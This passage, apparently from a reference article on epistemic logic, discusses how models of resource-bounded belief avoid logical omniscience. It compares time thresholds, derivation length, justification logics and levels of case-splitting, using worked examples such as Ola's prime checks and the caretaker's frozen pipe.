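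In artificial intelligence research, Aaron Kaplan and Lenhart Schubert's *A Computational Model of Belief* (2000) proposed a similar model, which treats a believer as a machine with two operations. TELL takes a sentence that the agent has learned and updates the machine's state. ASK takes a sentence and returns "yes" or "no" after a finite computation, but the definition sets no specific time limit. The agent believes a sentence if ASK returns "yes". To find out whether a colleague believes q, someone can TELL her own machine what she knows the colleague believes, and then ASK it about q. Kaplan and Schubert set out conditions under which such simulations give correct results.

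### Putting a time on the answer

Ho Ngoc Duc added a time limit to the notation in his doctoral thesis, *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (2001). He uses two operators:

- Kⁿφ: if someone asks the agent about φ, it can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time.
- K^∃φ: the agent can reliably derive this answer in some finite time.

The thesis section *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* explains why the number matters. Suppose an agent has an hour to finish a job and does not yet know what to do. It may still be able to work out a plan and carry it out in time. To predict what it will do, we need to know what it can work out within the hour as well as what it already knows. The same applies to a chess player with limited time for the next move.

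The word "reliably" excludes luck. Someone may hit a target a kilometre away once without being able to do it again. Similarly, an agent with many procedures may happen to pick a fast one, when another would have taken very long or never stopped. Duc requires that the agent be able to select a suitable procedure for the question. If we count the selection as part of the algorithm, as Soysal does, the time spent selecting counts too.

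Duc assumes that when an agent's special methods fail, it falls back on a general theorem prover, which will eventually find a proof of any theorem of the agent's logic. So K^∃φ is true for every such theorem φ, and K^∃ is closed under modus ponens. His agents are therefore logically omniscient if they have unlimited time, but they can fail to work out a great deal within any fixed time n.

Soysal finds this assumption too strong, because someone can know a theorem by remembering that an expert told her it was true, without being able to prove it. Soysal also finds it slightly counterintuitive to have infinitely many kinds of knowledge, one for each n, when our ordinary notion of knowledge has no number attached.

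### Soysal's threshold

Soysal's own model uses a single time limit, the threshold ε, which she takes to be a few seconds. Her main example is Ola, who knows that adding 2 to a number ending in 2 changes the last digit to 4. Ola has never thought about the number 19,822, but if someone asks her whether 19,822 + 2 = 19,824, she immediately says "yes". In Soysal's model, Ola believed this before she was asked.

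Ola also knows that her school has 6,299 students, and she can use this to order the right amount of school gear. But if someone asks her whether 6,299 is prime, she can't answer right away. It is prime, and the obvious way to check is to divide it by each of the 22 primes below its square root, which is about 79.4. At five seconds per division, this would take her nearly two minutes. So she believes that there are 6,299 students but not that their number is prime.

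The local algorithm describes what an agent would do in her present state if someone asked whether a sentence was true and she wanted to answer correctly. It can change over time and can use different methods for different questions. Ola might divide 55,579 by one number after another to check whether it is prime, but answer "no" at once for a large number ending in 4. Soysal's "no" means the agent answers that the sentence is not true, and "?" means she doesn't know or gives up. In the example of the coin under the cup, the answer to both "heads" and "tails" is now "?".

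Like Bjerring and Skipper, Soysal assumes that there is an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent list of sentences. A world is open to the agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every sentence to which her algorithm returns "yes" within ε is true there.
- No sentence to which her algorithm returns "no" within ε is true there.

Belief is still truth at every open world. Soysal then proves that an agent believes φ if and only if her local algorithm returns "yes" to φ within ε. The proof has two parts:

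1. Suppose the algorithm returns "yes" to φ within ε. By the first condition, φ is true at every open world, so the agent believes φ.
2. Suppose the agent believes φ. Let Y be the list of all the sentences to which her algorithm returns "yes" within ε. Some world makes exactly the sentences in Y true. It meets the first condition because all of Y is true there, and it meets the second because the algorithm never gives two answers to the same sentence. So this world is open to her. Since she believes φ, φ is true there, which means that φ is in Y.

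For knowledge, the answer also has to be correct. Soysal calls an algorithm veridical about a sentence if its "yes" or "no" to that sentence is right. This is less demanding than soundness, which covers every sentence. One mistaken "yes" makes an algorithm unsound, but a person who is wrong about the capital of Australia can still know how many students her school has. But a lucky guess can be veridical. Soysal treats veridicality as a minimum and suggests that one could also require the algorithm to be right in similar circumstances.

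### What the impossible worlds add

Given this result, it is not obvious why the model includes worlds. We use the agent's answers to decide which worlds are open to her, then use those worlds to define her beliefs, which turn out to match the answers. So the worlds cannot explain why Ola says "yes" to one question and hesitates over another, though Soysal has other reasons for including them.

One aim is to keep the standard picture of learning, on which we learn something by ruling out possibilities. When Ola works out that 6,299 is prime, the worlds where it isn't prime are no longer open to her. Soysal mentions a simpler combination, which Halpern and Pucella suggest in passing, with only one open world, which makes exactly the sentences in Y true. This would give Ola the same beliefs, but learning would then replace one world with another instead of ruling any out.

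Soysal also wants to cover knowledge that people cannot put into words. Stalnaker's examples include the shrewd but inarticulate chess player mentioned earlier and an experienced outfielder who knows where to run to catch a ball but could not say where it will land. Stalnaker defined believing p as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where p and one's other beliefs were true. If we use only possible worlds, this definition leads back to logical omniscience. If p entails q, the possible worlds where p is true are exactly those where p and q are both true. Someone disposed to act in ways that suit the first set of worlds is also disposed to act in ways that suit the second, so anyone who believes p also believes q.

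Once we include impossible worlds, p is true at some worlds where q is not, so the two sets of worlds differ and the argument fails. Soysal can therefore let "yes" stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if the sentence were true, including running to the right place. This seems to be her best reason for including impossible worlds.

A further reason is that the objects of belief can be propositions, understood as sets of worlds, instead of sentences. This benefit is limited, because any two sentences differ in truth value at some impossible world, so "it is cold and windy" and "it is windy and cold" express different propositions. Soysal acknowledges that distinctions this fine are a disadvantage of the approach.

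Another odd result is that if Ola has no answer to either "the coin shows heads" or its negation, then both are true in some world open to her. She can still answer "no" to the single sentence "the coin shows heads and does not show heads", so Soysal does not think this is clearly a problem. Soysal has also developed similar models that use only possible worlds, one of them with Kipper and Kocurek, so the idea of timing an agent's answers does not depend on impossible worlds.

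### Believing before anyone asks

Bjerring and Skipper would say that Ola comes to believe that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824 when the question prompts her to infer it. Duc took a similar view in an earlier chapter of his thesis. According to *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions*, someone who accepts a rule and knows its premises still has to perform the inference before she knows the conclusion, even an obvious one.

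Soysal disagrees because she holds the common philosophical view that a belief either consists in dispositions to act and speak in certain ways or is what underlies them. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, will go there when she wants a beer and will say "yes" if asked whether there is any. Ola has the corresponding dispositions about the sum before anyone mentions it. She needs a short calculation to act on them, but a disposition can exist before anything triggers it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

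Soysal also appeals to what we would ordinarily say. In Bjerring and Skipper's example of the rain and the wet streets, someone can say at once that the streets are wet. Soysal thinks we would clearly judge that this person already believes they are.

She adds that my belief that the streets are wet explains why I can say so immediately. This is less convincing because, in her model, believing that the streets are wet is equivalent to being able to say so in time. The explanation therefore has to come from the algorithm that produces the answer. Bjerring and Skipper can also explain the answer, with the two beliefs and one inference.

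A better argument is that people need some computation to use even the beliefs they clearly have. Ola has to retrieve the number of students from memory, which takes time. If needing any processing to answer a question meant that she did not yet believe the answer, she would not believe that there are 6,299 students either. If we allow some processing, we have to say how much or what kind, and ε is one way to do so.

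If n and ε both fit the agent, the two theories will often predict the same replies, but they describe her differently before she is asked. To explain why the person in poor health puts on a winter jacket, Bjerring and Skipper must assume that she has inferred she should wear it, while Soysal need only assume that she could have reached this conclusion in a few seconds.

### Why easy consequences can remain out of reach

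On Soysal's view, an agent believes whatever she can easily work out. The view still avoids the collapse argument because it also counts the time she takes to reach the premises.

Suppose the time limit ε is 5 seconds. Someone asks a bus driver whether the number 14 stops at the hospital. He goes through the route in his head and says "yes" after 3 seconds. He also takes 3 seconds to say "yes" for the number 22. If someone asks whether both buses stop there, he has to go through both routes and then spend another second combining the results, for a total of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 seconds. So he believes that the 14 stops at the hospital and that the 22 does, but he does not believe the conjunction.

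The caretaker's beliefs about the frozen pipe work the same way. Suppose she needs 1 second to recall each of her original beliefs and 1 second for each use of modus ponens:

| Conclusion | Recalling beliefs | Applying modus ponens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| q: a pipe has burst | 2 seconds | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| r: the cellar has flooded | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| s: the boiler has gone out | 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

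With the same threshold, she believes q and r but not s. When asked about the boiler, she has to work out r before she can infer s, and working out r alone takes 5 seconds. The collapse argument leaves out this time. It concludes that she believes s because s is only one inference away from r and r → s, both of which she believes.

Soysal distinguishes between what an agent can easily access from her beliefs and what she can easily access overall. The first ignores the time it takes to reach the beliefs themselves. The caretaker can easily get from r and r → s to s, but she cannot easily access s overall. She therefore misses s, even though it is one step from two beliefs she holds. In Soysal's model, this can happen because the premises take too long to reach, without any failure of logic.

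A questioner can still lead the caretaker to s by asking about the cellar first. If she remembers her answer, recalling r now takes 1 second, recalling r → s takes another and the inference takes a third, so she can reach s in 3 seconds. This change in her state gives her a belief she lacked before. In this model she can also lose her belief that the cellar has flooded, for example if she gets tired and needs 6 seconds to reach r.

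Soysal thinks such cases also count against Jago, who holds that nobody determinately misses a trivial consequence of what she knows. Suppose the threshold is vague and could be anywhere between 4 and 6 seconds. The driver needs 3 seconds for each bus and 7 for both. Wherever we put the threshold in that range, he believes each conjunct but not the conjunction, so he determinately misses the conjunction.

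### Constraints on competent agents

Nothing so far makes these agents logically competent. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, another section of his thesis, Duc asks for a logic of knowledge that describes agents who are rational but still possible to build.

Soysal adds competence through constraints on the local algorithm. They need not apply to every believer. She mentions Nolan's example of someone who is convinced that a god is beyond logic and believes that this god both exists and doesn't exist. The general model allows for such a person, but a modeller who wants to describe competent agents can adopt some or all of the following:

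- The agent eventually answers "yes" to every tautology, a sentence that is true because of its "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. She answers "yes" to basic ones, such as "if it is raining, it is raining", within ε.
- If she would eventually answer "yes" to φ and to ψ, she would eventually answer "yes" to "φ and ψ", and the other way round.
- She answers "yes" to "not φ" exactly when she answers "no" to φ, and "no" to "not φ" exactly when she answers "yes" to φ.
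- If she can answer "yes" to φ in i units of time and to ψ in j, she can answer "yes" to "φ and ψ" in i + j + k, where k is small.
- If she answers "yes" to "φ and ψ", she answers "yes" to φ and to ψ at least as quickly.

Soysal suggests that the same constraints could describe what it takes to have the concept of "and" or "not". Some philosophers hold that a person has the concept of "and" only if she is disposed to infer p from "p and q" when someone brings p to her attention.

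The constraints that require an answer only "eventually" set no time limit, so an agent could satisfy them by answering after a century. If we add similar constraints for "or" and "if", a competent agent would eventually answer "yes" to everything she could derive in propositional logic from what she accepts. She would be omniscient about that logic in the sense of Duc's K^∃. This does not make her omniscient in her beliefs, because many of the answers would take longer than ε.

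But the "eventually" constraints do have consequences for belief. Soysal shows that if an agent believes φ, she does not believe "not φ". Her algorithm returns "yes" to φ, so by the third constraint it returns "no" to "not φ", and it cannot also return "yes". Parikh's definition of endorsement allows someone to endorse both, though he remarks that few people are that "out of it".

Together, the first three constraints have the much stronger consequence that a competent agent cannot have beliefs that contradict each other in propositional logic, however well hidden the contradiction is. If she did, she would eventually answer "yes" to their conjunction by the second constraint, and "no" to its negation by the third. But the negation is a tautology, so by the first constraint she would answer "yes" to it, and she cannot give both answers. The author who believes every sentence in her book,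 and also believes that they are not all true, would therefore not be competent. This seems too strict, so a modeller who wants to describe ordinary competent people should probably drop one of the three constraints.

The fourth constraint, on combining two answers, is compatible with the bus driver's case. With k = 1, it requires that he be able to answer the combined question in 7 seconds. He can, but 7 seconds is still above the threshold.

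The last constraint implies that anyone who believes a conjunction also believes both parts. Soysal offers a possible counterexample from research on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. In the original experiment, participants read about Linda, a very bright, outspoken 31-year-old who majored in philosophy and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Parikh reports that 89% of respondents rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Soysal suggests that because the conjunction fits the description better, someone might also judge it true more quickly than one of its parts. For example, if the threshold is 2 seconds and someone needs 1.5 seconds for the conjunction but 3 for "Linda is a bank teller", she believes the conjunction without believing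 that part of it.

The experiment measured probability judgments, not response times, so it shows at most that such a case is plausible. Soysal leaves open whether a competent agent would be at least as fast with the parts, and treats the constraint as optional.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Nothing about Ola seems to settle whether ε should be 4 seconds, 5 or 6. Soysal accepts this and lets the threshold depend on the context in which we ascribe the belief. She follows Stalnaker, who thought that accessibility comes in degrees and that we draw the line somewhat arbitrarily in different situations. If a quiz requires split-second answers, we might say that someone who needs 4 seconds does not know the answer, though in ordinary conversation we would say that she does.

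This is a reasonable account of how we use "believe", and other vague words also have standards that shift with context. But it means that two people can disagree about whether Ola believes something only because they have different thresholds in mind, even though they agree about everything she can do. To avoid this, they would have to state the threshold, which brings them close to Duc's Kⁿ. His notation may not match our ordinary notion of knowledge, but unlike a single threshold, it distinguishes someone who just misses the limit from someone who would need three weeks.

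### Would a faster processor have more beliefs?

Suppose we move a program and all its data to a computer that runs twice as fast. An answer that used to take 7 seconds now takes 3.5. If ε is 5 seconds, the program has acquired a belief, even though it has received no new information and runs the same algorithm.

One could avoid this result by measuring ε in machine instructions instead of seconds. The two computers would then have the same beliefs. Halpern and colleagues note that computer scientists usually mean the number of instructions when they discuss an algorithm's running time. But the threshold would lose the connection with action that motivated it. If a robot finishes calculating where a ball will land only after the ball has landed, it cannot use the result to catch the ball, no matter how few instructions the calculation takes.

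It seems better to accept the result. If beliefs are dispositions to act, then a faster machine can have more of them, because it can do more before it is too late. The faster machine has no more information about the world than the slower one, but more of that information is available to it.

This does make logical omniscience possible about small subjects. Parikh describes someone called Jill, whose beliefs leave open only two ways in which three sentences could be true or false. She can check any compound of the three against both and so get every consequence right, though she has to do the calculations. A fast computer can do the same for larger subjects, but extra speed extends its range only slightly. Suppose a program tests for tautologies by trying every combination of truth values, at a billion combinations per second. A sentence with 32 different sentence letters has about 4.3 billion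 combinations and takes 4.3 seconds, while one with 33 letters takes 8.6 seconds. If ε is 5 seconds, doubling the program's speed lets it believe the tautologies with 33 letters but not those with 34.

### Answers formed on the spot

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about, such as her belief about where she was born. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief when the matter comes up. Both can lead to a quick "yes", so we can't distinguish them by how long a person takes to answer.

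A person sometimes gets new information between the question and the answer. If someone asks you whether it is past four, you may look at the clock and say "yes" within two seconds, but this does not mean you believed it before you looked. Soysal first describes the local algorithm as what the agent would do if someone asked her, which does not clearly exclude such cases. Halpern and colleagues' version excludes them because their algorithm works only on the data the agent already has. One can add the same restriction to Soysal's model.

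Other cases involve no new information. Someone asks whether your kitchen table is wider than your front door, and you picture both and say "yes" after three seconds. Audi's distinction suggests that you formed the belief just then, and Bjerring and Skipper would agree. Soysal could reply that you would have acted on the comparison before anyone asked, for example by not trying to carry the table through the door the wrong way round. She could also repeat Stalnaker's point that storage in memory is a poor test of belief. Whether you retrieve the answer or construct it matters if we want to know how long you have held an opinion, but not much if we want to know what you can do now.

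The objection is harder to answer when the question makes someone form an opinion she might not have formed a moment later. Suppose a friend asks someone who has never considered moving to Lisbon whether she would be happy there. It is a rainy day, and she says "yes" after two seconds, but on a sunny day she would have said "no". In Soysal's model, she believes on the rainy day that she would be happy there, even if nobody asks her. One could require for belief that small changes in the agent's mood or circumstances would not change her answer. Ola would meet this requirement for 19,822 + 2 because the weather makes no difference to her arithmetic. Soysal suggests a related requirement for knowledge, that the algorithm also be right in similar circumstances.

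## Why short proofs can be slow to find and long ones quick

Counting steps and timing answers gave the same result for the caretaker only because we assumed that she goes straight to the right premises and needs the same time for every inference. Soysal argues that in general a short derivation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a conclusion to be easy, because an agent may search for a long time before she finds the derivation, or may reach the conclusion without it, for instance by remembering it.

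### Short derivations that are hard to find

One multiplication shows that 1,022,117 is composite, since 1009 × 1013 = 1,022,117. But suppose Ola has to find the factors first, and divides the number by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The smaller factor, 1009, is the 169th prime, so she fails 168 times before she succeeds. At five seconds per division, this takes about 14 minutes.

Someone with a better method can be much faster. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat looked for factors by trying to write a number as the difference of two squares. The first square above 1,022,117 is 1011², which is 1,022,121. The difference is 4, or 2², so the number is 1011² − 2² = (1011 − 2) × (1011 + 2). The method works at the first attempt here because the two factors are close together. The proof that the number is composite is the same for Ola as for someone who knows Fermat's method, so its length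 cannot explain why she takes so much longer.

Finding a short proof can take a long time even when every step is simple. Suppose a conclusion is five steps away and 20 inferences apply at each step. That gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, five-step sequences. If only one of them leads to the conclusion, someone who tries one sequence per second could need about 37 days to find it.

The actual number of sequences depends on the rules and on how the agent searches. If the order of some steps does not matter, several sequences amount to the same derivation. The agent could also search forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, and look for a place where the two searches meet. If she has 20 options per step in each direction, exploring three steps forwards and two backwards makes 8,000 + 400 sequences. But some standard rules apply in infinitely many ways. From "p" one can infer "p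 or q" for any q, so an agent with this rule always has infinitely many useless next steps available.

Soysal uses this point against Bjerring and Skipper's account of competence. Requiring an agent to immediately recognize every sentence that has a short derivation from her beliefs would be too demanding, since few people could do that. But it is not enough that a short derivation exists and would lead her to the conclusion if she followed it. If asked whether the streets are wet, she might not think of applying modus ponens to her two beliefs about the rain, or she might try many other inferences first. She would then fail Bjerring and Skipper's own test, which is whether she can answer "yes" at once.

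Solaki and colleagues could avoid the problem for single inferences, because their agents can use only the rules available to them. Soysal suggests counting a rule as available only if the agent would apply it within a short time when suitably prompted, which would make search time part of the model.

### Long derivations with quick answers

In Soysal's example, an agent easily reaches a conclusion with a long derivation because she remembers it. She may have read that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. She can then say so at once, though the proof is so long that mathematicians needed a computer for it.

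Bjerring and Skipper have a good reply to this example. Their measure counts steps from everything the agent believes, not just from the axioms. If she remembers the theorem, she already believes it, so she can reach it in zero steps. The example does show that the length of a proof from the axioms is a poor guide to what she can answer.

A better example is a conclusion the person has never considered. Suppose she believes p₁ and 999 conditionals, from p₁ → p₂ to p₉₉₉ → p₁₀₀₀. Deriving p₁₀₀₀ takes 999 applications of modus ponens, or almost 17 minutes at one second each. Yet anyone who sees the pattern will immediately say that p₁₀₀₀ is true. We could shorten the derivation by adding a rule that leads from the start of an unbroken chain of conditionals to its end. This would describe her better, but we would be adding the rule because she answers quickly.

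A quick answer of this kind can also be wrong. Suppose the conditional p₆₁₃ → p₆₁₄ is missing, so that p₁₀₀₀ no longer follows. Someone who applies modus ponens one step at a time will notice the gap, but someone who looks only at the beginning and end of the list will still say "yes". In Soysal's model, this second person believes p₁₀₀₀ whether or not the conditional is missing. Her answer shows that she is ready to act on p₁₀₀₀, though she may have no derivation of it.

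### Artemov and Kuznets's two tests

Logicians have also studied a more general form of the difference between having a short proof and being able to find one. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) starts by comparing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with chess. A logically omniscient agent who knew the rules could play both perfectly. Many adults know how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a strategy for chess and shown that it never loses. Artemov and Kuznets want a theory of knowledge that can represent this difference.

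They compare the size of a knowledge claim, which is a sentence of the form "the agent knows F", with the effort it takes to prove F. They call a logic's treatment of knowledge feasible in a weak or a strong sense:

- **Weak test:** there is a polynomial P such that whenever the logic proves a knowledge claim of size m about F, there is a proof of F of size at most P(m).
- **Strong test:** there is an algorithm that takes any such claim and constructs a proof of F in an amount of time that is polynomial in m.

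A polynomial is a sum of fixed powers, such as m² + 3m. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial growth as manageable and exponential growth as unmanageable. If m is 50, m² is 2,500 but 2ᵐ is about 1.1 quadrillion. A logic that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because an algorithm cannot write a very long proof in a short time.

The measure uses the size of the knowledge claim instead of the size of F because the claim can include information that helps someone check a proof. Artemov and Kuznets point out that stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone to know that it was true. By contrast, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem produced a long formal term from which another computer can reconstruct and check the proof. A knowledge claim that includes such a term is longer than the theorem itself.

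In standard modal logics, which use the operator K from the discussion of the standard model, knowledge claims contain no such information. "KF" is only one symbol longer than F. These logics would therefore pass the weak test only if every theorem had a proof whose size is polynomial in the theorem's length. Since they include propositional logic, every tautology would need such a proof.

Whether it is true depends on an open question about three classes of problems:

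- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every correct "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. For "is this number composite?", a pair of factors is such a certificate.
- co-NP contains the problems where every correct "no" has such a certificate. For "is this sentence a tautology?", it is enough to give one combination of truth values that makes the sentence false.

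If every tautology had a short proof that one could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that standard modal logics fail the weak test unless NP = co-NP, and fail the strong test unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe both equations are false, but no one has proved it.

The result covers the common modal logics of knowledge and many logics of belief. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, mention the belief logics K5, K45 and KD45 as exceptions. In these logics, an agent believes that if she believes p, then p is true, but this conditional is not a theorem. The tests would therefore require a proof of something the logic cannot prove.

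Measuring proofs by their number of lines, which is close to derivation length, does not help the modal logics. If they have modus ponens, a finite list of axiom patterns, and a rule that lets the agent know every theorem, they still fail the weak test unless NP = co-NP. Saying only that the agent can come to know F after some effort, as Duc does in an earlier chapter of his thesis, does not help either. Artemov and Kuznets point out that the claim would have to include how much effort she needs.

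### Putting the steps into the claim

Artemov and Kuznets therefore introduce a logic with a numbered operator, which we can write Kₙ. An axiom takes one step. If an agent can reach A → B in n steps and A in m, she can reach B in m + n + 1. The logic covers only what the agent can know without special premises, but we can apply the same count to the caretaker if we count each of her original beliefs as one step. She then needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps to reach q, 5 to reach r and 7 to reach s.

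This logic passes the weak test if we measure proofs in lines. In a suitable system, proving that the agent can reach F in n steps never takes more than n lines. This is enough to pass only if the number n adds n units to the size of the claim. If we counted only its digits, "1,000" would add four units to a claim whose proof might have a thousand lines. Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that the logic is crude and that counting lines is of no use for actual computation, because individual lines can be very long.

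Justification logics include more information. They contain claims of the form "t : F", where t is a term that records why the agent knows F. A constant in t stands for an axiom. The term s · t records an application of modus ponens to what s and t justify, and s + t justifies everything that either s or t does. Artemov and Kuznets study six such logics, called J, JD, JT, J4, JD4 and LP, which correspond to the modal logics K, D, T, K4, D4 and S4. Whether they pass depends on how much the claim reveals about the proof:

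| Form of the knowledge claim | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| KF, in standard modal logics | fails unless NP = co-NP | fails unless P = NP |
| KₙF, with the number of steps | passes if we count lines | no result given |
| t : F, where a constant may stand for several axiom patterns | passes | no result given |
| t : F without "+", where each constant stands for at most one axiom pattern | passes | passes |
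| t : F together with a finite list of the axioms its constants stand for | passes | passes |

The "+" and the ambiguous constants leave choices open. If a term could refer to several axioms, an algorithm may have to try many combinations before it finds the right one. Without these choices, it can reconstruct the proof step by step.

These logics pass with proof systems that Artemov and Kuznets construct for the purpose. For the strong test, the claim "t : F" can even serve as the proof of F, since an algorithm can quickly check whether the claim is valid. This is legitimate, but most of the work has gone into finding t. Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that if we have only F, finding a suitable claim may be infeasible or even impossible.

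For example, if someone tells Ola that 1,022,117 is composite because it equals 1009 × 1013, she can quickly turn this into a proof. But this does not tell us whether she could have found the factors herself. The tests measure how informative a knowledge claim is, which is useful for recording or passing on what someone knows, but they do not measure what an agent can work out from her initial beliefs.

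The tests also concern growth as claims get longer. A polynomial limit could be m¹⁰⁰, so we cannot use it to find out whether the caretaker will answer within 5 seconds.

### Levels of effort

Another group of logicians measures effort in a way that takes search into account but does not mention seconds. In the logic of Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, beliefs come in numbered levels. A sentence is in level k if the agent can confirm it by considering separate cases, with at most k such splits nested inside one another. The definition has two parts:

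1. Level 0 contains what someone has told the agent and what follows by a few simple operations.
2. A sentence is in level k + 1 if there is some p such that the sentence is in level k when the agent assumes p, and also in level k when she assumes "not p".

*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) uses a similar system and gives the example of Sally, whose father is either Frank or Fred. If her father is Frank, Frank is rich, and if her father is Fred, Fred is rich. The conclusion that Frank or Fred is rich is in level 1, because the agent has to consider each possible father.

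The main operation at level 0 is unit propagation. If the agent knows that at least one of several alternatives is true and that all but one are false, she can conclude that the remaining one is true. Since "if p then q" amounts to "not p, or q", this includes modus ponens for simple sentences. All the caretaker's conclusions are therefore in level 0, and so is p₁₀₀₀ at the end of the long chain.

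Some shorter derivations need a higher level. Klassen and colleagues mention an agent who knows "p or q" and "if p or q, then r". She can derive r with one application of modus ponens, but r is not in level 0 because she does not know which of p and q is true. If she splits on p, she can reach r in both cases, so r is in level 1.

| Conclusion | Applications of modus ponens | Level |
|---|---|---|
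| r, from "p or q" and "if p or q, then r" | 1 | 1 |
| s, from the caretaker's beliefs | 3 | 0 |
| p₁₀₀₀, from p₁ and 999 conditionals | 999 | 0 |

The first row seems wrong for people. Someone who is told "if it is Saturday or Sunday, the museum is open" and learns that it is the weekend does not need to consider Saturday and Sunday separately to conclude that the museum is open. Klassen and colleagues want to describe what is obvious to an agent with common sense, but say that comparing their logic with how people perform will take more work.

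The levels are more convincing as a measure for machines. Level 0 is closed under unit propagation, so an agent who believes p₁ and the conditionals also believes everything further along the chain. The collapse argument is not a problem here, because a computer can carry out unit propagation quickly and there are many logical consequences that unit propagation cannot derive. However, every consequence appears in some level, so an agent who could spend unlimited effort would be logically omniscient. If her beliefs contradicted each other, she would eventually believe everything.

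### When a fixed level is feasible

Klassen and colleagues show that for any fixed k, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence is in level k. They assume that each sentence the agent has been told is in disjunctive normal form, meaning it is a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of simple sentences or their negations. Rewriting a long sentence in this form can take exponential time, but rewriting many short ones is practical.

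The system of Chen and colleagues uses sentences of a different form, conjunctions of disjunctions. They cite a procedure by Schwering whose running time is at most proportional to 2ᵏ × mᵏ⁺³, where m is the combined length of the agent's information and the question. This bound is polynomial in m if k is fixed, but the exponent increases with k. For m = 1,000, each additional level multiplies the bound by 2,000, so the approach is useful only if low levels are enough for most purposes. Chen and colleagues report that Schwering's experiments support this for Sudoku and Minesweeper.

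The problem becomes much harder if k is part of the question instead of fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It therefore seems harder than reasoning in the same language without any limit, which is in co-NP, because a limited reasoner has to choose its splits well instead of splitting on everything.

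Suppose we want to know whether Mara's dog is indoors, and we have four pieces of information:

- If Mara is at home and it is raining, the dog is indoors.
- If Mara is at home and it is not raining, the dog is indoors.
- If Mara is at work and her neighbour is away, the dog is indoors.
- If Mara is at work and her neighbour is not away, the dog is indoors.

Two nested splits are enough if we start with whether Mara is at home or at work. If she is at home, we then split on the weather, and if she is at work, on the neighbour. But if we start with the weather and then split on where Mara is, we still cannot tell where the dog is when she is at work. The more splits a reasoner may use, the more such plans it may have to compare.

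A sentence can be in level 2 even though an agent who makes two badly chosen splits will miss it. Like derivation length, the level is a limit on the best possible reasoning. The fixed-level results show that for small k a program can check all the relevant splits in a reasonable time, so it cannot miss the good ones. Bjerring and Skipper's model has no such guarantee, because it allows any rules and does not describe how the agent searches.

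### What step counts explain

Chen and colleagues think that levels let us control effort "in a comprehensible and explainable way", unlike stopping an ordinary theorem prover after a set time. If the prover has no answer after 5 seconds, we cannot tell whether it was about to find one. It might have succeeded on a faster computer, or if it had tried the same inferences in a different order. But whether a sentence is in level 1 does not depend on the computer.

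One can defend derivation length for the same reason. It is public, in that people who disagree about whether r is two steps from the caretaker's beliefs can write down a derivation and check it. To find out how long she needs, they would have to ask her, and the question might change what she believes. The choice of proof system matters, but perhaps less than it seems. Artemov and Kuznets note that replacing one set of axioms for propositional logic with another makes only a polynomial difference. That is small enough for their tests, but it could still matter to someone deciding whether n should be 2 or 5.

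The length of a proof can also help explain why a conclusion is hard to reach. If 20 inferences are available at each step, there are 8,000 sequences of three steps and 3.2 million of five. Klassen and colleagues ask how an instructor could help her students by telling them before an exam that she expects it to be easy. One answer is that the students can ignore long solutions. If they know that every answer takes at most three steps, they need to try at most 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 sequences. Saying only that a problem takes a student longer than five minutes doesn't explain why it is hard for her.

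This is a fair criticism of a time limit on its own, but Soysal's model also includes the algorithm. Ola needs 14 minutes for 1,022,117 because she divides by 169 primes. This is a good explanation, and it also involves steps, but they are the steps of her search, and nearly all of them are missing from the proof. The time she takes is the number of steps in her search multiplied by the average time per step. The derivation length is only the smallest number of steps she could take using the rules in question, and p₁₀₀₀ shows that she might not use them.

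Step counts seem more useful for criticizing a reasoner. Suppose someone needs ten minutes for every application of modus ponens. Soysal's general definition implies only that this person does not believe that the streets are wet. If we count steps, we can add that they missed a conclusion one inference away. Soysal can say this too, but only by adding constraints on competent agents, such as a limit on how long they take to combine two answers. That constraint is a rule of inference with a time limit. So even a theory that measures access by time needs some logic to determine which conclusions ought to be quick.

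### Algorithms as proof systems

A more ambitious defense of step counts starts from the fact that every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, corresponds to a formal system. If an agent's algorithm can run on such a machine, there is a proof system whose steps match the algorithm's. Timing her answers may then seem to be just another way of counting inferences.

Ola's divisions show how this could work. Suppose each line of a derivation before the last has the form "no prime up to d divides 1,022,117". If the next prime does not divide the number either, one rule leads to the next line. If it does, another rule leads to "1,022,117 is composite". Starting with no primes tried, she reaches the conclusion in 169 steps, one for each division. Only one step is possible at each stage, so she never has to search for the right one.

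Soysal accepts this correspondence but replies that the system would look very different from a standard logical one, with rules nothing like modus ponens. The example supports her, because a derivation in an ordinary system of arithmetic can leave out the failed divisions, while one in Ola's system includes them. Someone who used Fermat's method would have another system, with a much shorter derivation of the same conclusion.

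Bjerring and Skipper leave the choice of R open, so they could in principle include rules of this kind. The number of steps would then be a good guide to how long the agent takes, and it would still not depend on the speed of her hardware. But the step count would no longer be public in the way that made it attractive, because we would have to know her algorithm to write the rules, and we would have to change them whenever she learned a better method.

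## Assigning probabilities before a proof is found

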